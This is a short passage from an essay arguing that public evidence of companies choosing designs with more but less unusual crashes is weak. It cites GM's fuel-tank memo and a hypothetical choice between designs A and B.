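That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company has reason not to write such things down, as GM learned from its fuel-tank memo. The clearest proof would be a company rejecting a design with fewer crashes because too many of the crashes were strange, as in the choice between A and B. No public example seems to exist, and any company that made that choice would be unlikely to publish it.
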